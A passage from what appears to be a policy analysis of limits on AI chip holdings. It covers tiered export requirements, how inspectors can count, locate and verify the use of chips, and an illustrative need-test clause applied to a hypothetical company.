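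| Size of purchase | Approximate H100-equivalents | Proposed requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 GB300s | Up to 2,500 | A faster approval process |
| Between 1,000 and 200,000 | 2,500 to 500,000 | Approval before applying for a licence, disclosure of business activities, openness about operations and possible American inspections |
| 200,000 or more, with one operator in one country | 500,000 or more | Investment in American AI infrastructure, and security assurances between governments |

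Kaplow's reasoning supports asking more of larger buyers. But the reported plan does not seem to have included a test of need. Middle-tier buyers would have had to disclose their business activities, though the report mentions no requirement that the number of chips match those activities.

The main extra requirement in the top tier was money. Earlier American licences for the United Arab Emirates required the country to invest one dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. A rich government could meet that condition even for chips it didn't need, while a poorer government that needed every chip might be unable to. Tom's Hardware calculates that such terms would double the cost of the hardware for foreign buyers, but this is probably an overstatement because the buyers would also own their investments.

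The plan would also have needed a good definition of the holder. The top tier applied to clusters that one entity operated in one country, so a company with 150,000 GB300s in France and another 150,000 in Japan would apparently have stayed in the middle tier. The report describes the bottom tier in terms of shipments, so the department would have needed a rule for adding up small shipments to the same buyer.

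The Commerce Department confirmed only that officials were discussing how to formalise the approach behind its Middle East deals. It denied reviving the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". The plan had apparently not become law by November 2026. Holland & Knight's list of the main changes in that month's rule omits the three tiers, and the rule replaced worldwide licensing with narrower controls.

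Companies had good reason to object to disclosing their business plans, even apart from the risk that competitors might see them. The Commerce Department said it wanted to promote exports of the "American tech stack", so a French cloud company would have had to explain its strategy to an agency that was helping its American rivals. Buyers in 18 allied countries would also have had to disclose their plans, and their governments might not have welcomed American inspectors. An independent auditor could reduce this problem by reading the plans and telling the regulator only how many chips they justify, although the regulator would then have to trust the auditor.

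A regulator that only wants to count chips needs much less information. Under the November rule, American companies can receive advanced chips in Malaysia and four other countries without a licence if the exporter files monthly reports. According to National Law Review, the reports must include the quantity and type of chips, their destination, any additional end users, and the parties' ultimate parents. Officials could use these reports to add up each corporate group's new chips, but not to tell whether the group needed them.

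### What inspectors can check

To enforce any limit on holdings, a regulator has to count chips and locate them. If the limit depends on need or purpose, the regulator also has to confirm what workloads the chips run. Two reviews from 2026 suggest that methods for counting chips are fairly mature, but that locating them works mainly for large sites and confirming workloads works only when the operator cooperates.

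Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. New chips are easier to count because inspectors could follow them from the factory.

Finding chips is harder than tracing their owners. Epoch AI matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities, although it used public sources and looked only for large sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. They conclude that finding hidden capacity will be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous work needs fewer chips. This weakness affects every kind of limit, since a need test is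 no better than a fixed cap at controlling chips that nobody can find.

The simplest evidence of what chips are doing comes from cloud providers' billing records. *Hardware-Level Governance* rates these records as usable now, because providers already track how many chips each customer uses and for how long. It also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to monitor each customer's chip-hours and set alerts that trigger as the customer approaches a legal threshold. Providers could do this without looking at the customer's data or code. But the records do not cover chips in a company's own buildings, and nobody combines records from different providers.

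For Alder, the cloud provider's records would cover only 5,000 of the 31,000 chips that the group controls directly. Alder itself keeps the records for the other 26,000. A company that rents its chips is therefore easier to check than one that owns them.

Software can also infer what a cluster is doing from its power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance* reports that such software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. If 20 of 1,000 clusters were secretly training models, software that correctly classified 95% of both training and non-training clusters would catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 innocent clusters. A flag could therefore help inspectors decide where to look, but it could not prove a breach.

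Meters built into chips could provide stronger evidence, but no working prototype can resist tampering. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but its makers designed them to find faults rather than detect cheating. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* suggest the last step could be faster, with security added to existing chips in one to two years if inspectors were already tracking them.

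Until such meters exist, a need or purpose test has to rely partly on trust. That may be acceptable within one country, where officials can demand records, question employees and punish false statements. It is much less acceptable between rival governments, which would more easily agree on a limit that inspectors can check by counting chips.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause illustrates, with example numbers, how a national law could combine a trigger with a need test. Unsold stock at chip makers would need separate rules.

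1. **Holder.** A company holds every AI chip whose work it has the right to direct, and every AI chip it owns whose work nobody else has the right to direct. Chips held by companies that it controls, or in which it owns more than half the shares, count as its own.
2. **Trigger.** A holder with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents must file a need statement each year. The regulator must review this number annually.
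3. **Need statement.** The holder must state how many chips it uses at its busiest, how many spares it keeps, and how many it requires for funded projects that start within six months. Work that another law prohibits does not count.
4. **Presumption.** Chips above the trigger are excess unless the holder shows that it probably needs them.
5. **Decision.** The regulator must set the holder's limit within 60 days and give written reasons. The limit lasts for 12 months, but the holder may apply to change it at any time.
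6. **Appeal.** The holder may appeal to an independent tribunal within 30 days. Until the tribunal decides, the holder may keep its chips but may not acquire more.
7. **Excess.** The holder must sell, rent out or seal any excess chips within 90 days of the final decision.

Alder holds 39,000 H100s under this clause, including the laboratory's 8,000, so it has to file a statement. The bank holds the 6,000 it rents from Alder, which puts it below the trigger. Alder declares that it needs 18,000 chips to serve customers at peak demand, 9,000 for research already under way and 3,000 as spares. It wants the other 9,000 for a new model, which it will start training in a year.

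The regulator accepts, based on contracts, electricity bills and usage records, that Alder needs the first 30,000 chips. It refuses the other 9,000 because the training starts too late, and sets a limit of 30,000. Alder appeals with evidence that its engineers must begin in five months to run tests for the new model on 4,000 chips. The tribunal accepts this and raises the limit to 34,000. Alder is then 5,000 chips over the limit, so it gives up the 5,000 it rents from the cloud provider, freeing them for another customer.

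If the law had counted only chips that Alder and its majority-owned companies own, Alder would have had 20,000, well below its proven need, and could have kept everything. Alder would probably also have kept everything if the regulator had borne the burden of proof, because Alder had money and a schedule for the new project.

The presumption makes Alder bear the consequences of some mistakes. If the training starts early, Alder has to rent chips again in a hurry, perhaps at a higher price. But if Alder exaggerated how many chips it needs to serve customers and the regulator believed it, other buyers go without those chips until at least the next review.

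The clause would do little by itself to prevent dangerous AI development. Training Alder's new model on 9,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% of their theoretical speed would take about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 28 times the level above which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. If no other law prohibited that run, Alder could apply again six months before the run started, and the regulator would have to let the company have all 9,000 chips.
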